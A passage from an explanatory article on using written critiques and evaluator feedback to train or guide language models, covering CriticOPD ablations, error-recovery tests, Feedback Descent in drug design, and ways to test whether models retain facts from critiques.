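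The generic message produced two-thirds of the full message's gain. The critique without the answer did only 0.6 points better than the generic message, which is about the size of the variation between training runs. The full message beat the generic one more clearly, by 1.8 points across three runs. However, the generic message isn't a pure placebo, because the critic apparently still chose where to cut the solution, so even this message came directly after an error.

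Giving the student only the answer worked worse than giving it no message. According to the paper, this is likely because the student reached the given answer without a corrected derivation, and so learned to state answers instead of working them out. Leaking the answer can also make a critic in a revise loop look better than it is.

The critique also helped the teacher. Accuracy fell from 53.7 to 52.5 percent when the student had the critique (without the answer) but the teacher scored the new ending without the critique.

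### A skill or a habit of checking

Training with CriticOPD nearly doubled the average length of the student's responses, from 5,300 to 10,200 tokens. The gain depends on a length limit high enough to fit these longer responses. The next table counts any response over the limit as wrong.

| Training | Limit of 16,000 tokens | Limit of 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 50.0 | 50.1 |
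| CriticOPD with the generic message | 50.9 | 52.9 |
| CriticOPD | 50.3 | 54.7 |

The real critique had an advantage over the generic message at the higher limit but not at the lower one. That advantage seems to come partly from a habit of working longer. But length alone doesn't explain it, because the two versions of CriticOPD wrote responses of similar length on the hardest tests.

A further experiment tested recovery from errors directly by having students continue from partial solutions to olympiad problems that weren't in the training data. The CriticOPD student did no better than the ordinary one when the partial solution was correct, but when it was wrong, the CriticOPD student succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often on average, and about 4 points more often near the end. This suggests that it got slightly better at recovering from mistakes, since a habit of writing more would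 not necessarily lead to more right answers.

In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested such a teacher on wrong solutions with known errors, using critiques from other problems as placebos. Showing the teacher a reference solution barely changed its probabilities at the errors, but showing it a critique made the erroneous text less likely. Each critique quoted a wrong sentence and gave a reason. The quote mainly directed the change to the right place, and the reason accounted for most of the correction. Without the reason, the correction on logic puzzles shrank from 0.62 to 0.16 standard deviations.

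When the teacher was given the critique, its most probable next word after an error was often "Wait", "But" or a similar word. On the logic puzzles, this happened at 24 percent of the examined positions that followed errors and 8 percent of the other examined positions. A student trained on these probabilities may well learn to stop and reconsider, especially after errors. The evidence from training is still limited, since the main run used 320 puzzles and 100 training steps.

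A model gains little from reconsidering its answer if it can't find the mistake. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that prompts made chemistry models backtrack more without making them more accurate. When told that an answer was wrong, whether or not it was, the models abandoned 22 to 32 percent of their right answers and corrected only about 6 percent of their wrong ones.

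### Keeping the feedback outside the weights

A system can also save the correction as text. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) stores an evaluator's comments in readable files that the model can open during later tasks. *Feedback Descent* (2025) instead accumulates feedback on a single piece of text, such as a prompt, a drawing in code or the written formula of a molecule. An evaluator compares a new candidate x with the best one so far, x*, and returns

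E(x, x*) → (p, r),

where p is 1 if the new candidate is better and 0 otherwise, and r is a written explanation of why the winner is better and how to improve it. A language model reads the accumulated explanations and writes the next candidate.

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes this process in drug design. One molecule has better overall drug-like properties but binds weakly to the target protein. The feedback shows that it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that helps a second molecule bind, so an editor can keep the first molecule's core and add the amine. The loop can keep improving for up to 1,000 rounds. On average, it needed 3.8 times fewer runs of the binding simulator than a specialised reinforcement learning method, and for several proteins it matched or beat the best of 260,000 known compounds.

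The comparison between Feedback Descent and the reinforcement learning method doesn't isolate the benefit of language. The evaluator gave Feedback Descent chemical properties and similar molecules from a database, while the reinforcement learning method received only a number. Feedback Descent also keeps its best candidates, so selection contributes to the result. Running the loop with explanations from unrelated molecules would measure how much the content of the explanations adds.

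The improved text and the record of feedback outlast the context. The molecule is still good, but the model is no better at designing one for another protein unless it reads the record again. Song and colleagues used their own version of Feedback Descent to improve the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B over five rounds. On Knights and Knaves, accuracy was 5.5 percent with the method and 5.8 percent without it. On story writing, where a language model gave the scores, the method reached 8.25 out of 10, compared with 6.83 from training on scalar reward. A prompt can evidently describe what earns a story a high score, but this one didn't enable a small model to solve logic puzzles.

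Adding a text note doesn't disturb what the weights already hold. Stanford AI Lab argues that this makes text promising for continual learning, because weight updates can erase earlier abilities. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiment, weight updates caused a small loss. The average score on unrelated tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 after training with feedback, and to 41.8 with GRPO.

### Testing for a retained fact

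None of these training experiments tests whether the model can recall a particular fact that a critique supplied. Most use new problems, which test skill well but can't show whether the model retained a fact. The CriticOPD student scored 67.9 percent on MMLU, compared with 67.1 after ordinary distillation, but its critiques were about mathematics, so there was little reason to expect a change in general knowledge.

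Research on *knowledge editing*, which changes individual facts in a model, offers stricter tests. *CRANE* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, notes that an edited model may answer the original question correctly but fail when the same knowledge is tested differently. One method stored corrections outside the model and retrieved them only for matching inputs, so a different photo of the same subject did not trigger the correction. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked 97 to 100 percent of the time with one model but only 22 percent with another, which relied on its existing knowledge instead. Fine-tuning the weights on the facts held up much better, succeeding 78 to 97 percent of the time across the different kinds of question. Weights can therefore retain a correction in a usable form, at least when training targets that fact directly.

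To test whether a model retains what critiques teach it, an experimenter could train it on corrections about invented footballers, then clear the context and ask which clubs they played for. Some questions should repeat the original wording, some should rephrase it, and others should require a further step, such as naming the city where the player lived. A control model would be trained on equally long critiques about other invented players. If only the first model named the right clubs, it would have retained the facts. If both models only said "I don't know" more often, they would have learned a general habit instead of the facts.
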